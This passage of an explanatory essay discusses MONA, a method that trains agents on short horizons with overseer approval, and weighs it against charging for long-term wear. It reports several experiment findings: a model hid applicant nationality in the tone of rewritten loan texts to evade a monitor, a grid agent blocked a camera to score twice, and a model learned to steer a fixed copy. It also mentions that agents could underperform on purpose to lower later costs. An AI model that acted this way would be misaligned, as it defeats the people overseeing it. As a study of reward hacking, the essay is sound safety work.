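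In the second experiment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to score almost perfectly, although a monitor found practically no mention of nationality. It conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. In one case it described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the forms, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70% and did not use nationality.

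The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But an agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, and a MONA agent did not. According to *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the team, MONA also removed this behavior from an agent that had already learned it.

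The experiments support the claim that a short horizon can prevent planned cheating. They provide less evidence about slow damage, since episodes last two steps in the language experiments and at most 50 in the grid. None tests an agent whose overseer must forecast a loss spread over thousands of episodes.

### When approval depends on outcomes

Trying out an action to improve an overseer's forecast can bring back cheating. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and based the approval on the result. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality without any explicit mention of it.

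This warning applies to some of the remedies for slow damage. Hindsight simulation shows a rater what followed from an assistant's advice, and a coding agent's reward could include a second agent's later success. Both methods give the overseer better information about harm, but they also reward the agent for reaching a good-looking outcome by any means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that raters should instead judge actions by foresight, and that other methods should deal with flattery and similar faults in single answers.

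MONA can't fix those faults. As the follow-up post notes, training on ratings of single answers already resembles MONA, because it optimizes for human approval over a short horizon. An assistant that flatters its user gets its reward in one step. If the rater can't foresee what months of agreeable answers will do, a short horizon doesn't correct the rater's mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways to construct approval by how much they depend on outcomes. An overseer who predicts an action's usefulness without watching what follows is among the safest. A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, comes next, but its traders might notice a hack and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the hack. Simulating the rest of the episode is riskier, particularly with the agent's own policy. Playing out the episode in the real environment and rewarding the result is ordinary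 reinforcement learning.

### The cost of relying on the overseer

Training with MONA almost always yields less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximize total reward. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it.

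An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval term correctly gives the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the paper proves that the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. The researchers also tested imperfect approval by adding random noise to it in Camera Dropbox. Noisier approval required a somewhat longer horizon to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without cheating. However, random noise is a milder test than an error like the cracked seal, which is in one direction and which the agent repeats in every episode.

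In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval with approval from small models trained on examples of intended and cheating behavior. The first two rows of the table come from data that the original team released.

| Training method | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
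| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

With the learned approval, the agent didn't cheat, but it rarely did the task either. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath also took the first two rows from the released results instead of retraining those agents, so the study doesn't independently replicate the main contrast.

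Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects MONA mainly because he expects it to limit what an agent can do. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he also worries that training meant to produce only short-term aims could accidentally produce long-term ones. A commenter replied that ordinary training also rewards actions over a limited period, so it shouldn't reinforce secret plans whose benefits come later. Byrnes answered that people plan much further ahead than the span of experience they learned from, as when a ten-year-old has a 30-year career plan. His argument concerns a future kind of AI that plans with a model of the world, and he offers no experiment.

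Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this objection. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks but can't guarantee that an agent won't attempt one, since an agent may learn goals that differ from its reward. A short-sighted agent may also carry out a hack without planning it, because each step happens to look good.

A reader of the team's post raised a more practical problem, that an agent might learn actions that please the overseer but don't work. The team replied that after clicking a wrong link, the agent can go back, and the overseer will approve of that. They also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. These corrections work for errors that show up at once, but if an overseer underestimates wear, the next step won't reveal the mistake.

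In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to try better monitoring before MONA, which they did not recommend for the systems of the time. The Qwen Team used a monitor and a task filter to nearly eliminate cheating by its coding agent, which supports that advice.

### A charge for wear as a form of approval

A price of damage has the same structure as MONA's approval term. This is an inference from the formulas and does not appear in the MONA paper or the battery studies. If each episode of running the factory machine counts as one step, r_I is the episode's earnings and r_A is minus the price times the damage. An agent that considers only the current episode then chooses gentle use, because its reward subtracts the later cost of the wear, which someone else has calculated.

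Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that looks one step ahead behaves optimally over the long run if the approval term equals the expected value of the next state under the best possible policy. For the machine, that value is V(h′), the end-of-episode value from which engineers can derive the charge for wear. A correct charge therefore leads to the same choices as this approval term, as long as one step uses only a small part of the machine's life and nothing else of lasting value changes.

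When an episode has many steps, adding an end-of-episode value to its return is closer to a limited-horizon version of MONA, which adds up the rewards over the next few steps and then adds the overseer's approval of the situation at the end. The agent can plan freely within a day, and the engineer's forecast covers the years after it.

If engineers set the penalty for damage with a formula that forecasts damage from load, they can inspect the formula. A penalty based on simulations of the agent's own policy depends more on outcomes, which the agent may be able to manipulate. That risk is probably acceptable for a battery model with a few known equations, which gives the agent little to manipulate, but less so for a simulated person.

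Basing the price of damage on the agent's past results adds another risk. Suppose the operator sets the price to last year's revenue per unit of damage. A long-horizon agent could earn less than it should for a while to lower the price it pays later. A short-horizon agent has no such incentive, so this kind of price is safer with short-horizon training.

### Choosing where to put the foresight

The case for including future damage in the reward is strongest when someone can predict that damage and set a reasonable penalty for it. The agent can then train on short episodes, and engineers can check the forecast separately. An agent with a long horizon needs complete lifetimes of experience to learn the same thing, and it can also learn to exploit loopholes that a short-horizon agent would not have time to use.

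A far-sighted agent has the advantage over a far-sighted reward when designers can recognize the final loss but don't know its causes. The repair bill for a broken machine includes the effects of heat, vibration and cracked seals, whether or not anyone has modeled them. This advantage depends on the reward including the full loss. If a user grows lonelier over a year but the reward measures only satisfaction, a longer horizon won't teach the agent about the loneliness.

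| System | Who can predict the damage | Quality of measurement | What else a long horizon could reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid battery | Engineers, for known causes of aging | Good, from capacity tests | Little, if the battery is too small to affect prices |
| Machine with an unknown fault | Nobody at first | Good once machines fail | Tricks with inspections and warranties |
| Codebase | Maintainers, in part | Partial, from tests and later work | Weaker tests for later changes |
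| Assistant's effect on a user | Psychologists, with much uncertainty | Poor, from delayed surveys | Users who are dependent or easier to please |

No experiment has compared the two approaches on the same slow damage, so these conclusions are judgments. For the battery, adding a wear penalty to the reward looks like the better choice. The assistant is the hardest case, because an overseer's forecast may be wrong, and a long horizon would reward the assistant for influencing the person whose answers determine its score.

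Engineers can also use a far-sighted agent to find damage and a short-sighted one to operate the machines. They could train the far-sighted agent on real test machines, because a simulator would include the faulty seal only if someone had programmed it. If the agent learned to avoid rapid starts, engineers could take a machine apart, find the crack and add it to the wear model. They should penalize the fault in the reward only once they understand it. Copying the agent's own value estimates into the reward would include the effect of the seal, but also that of the inspection trick.
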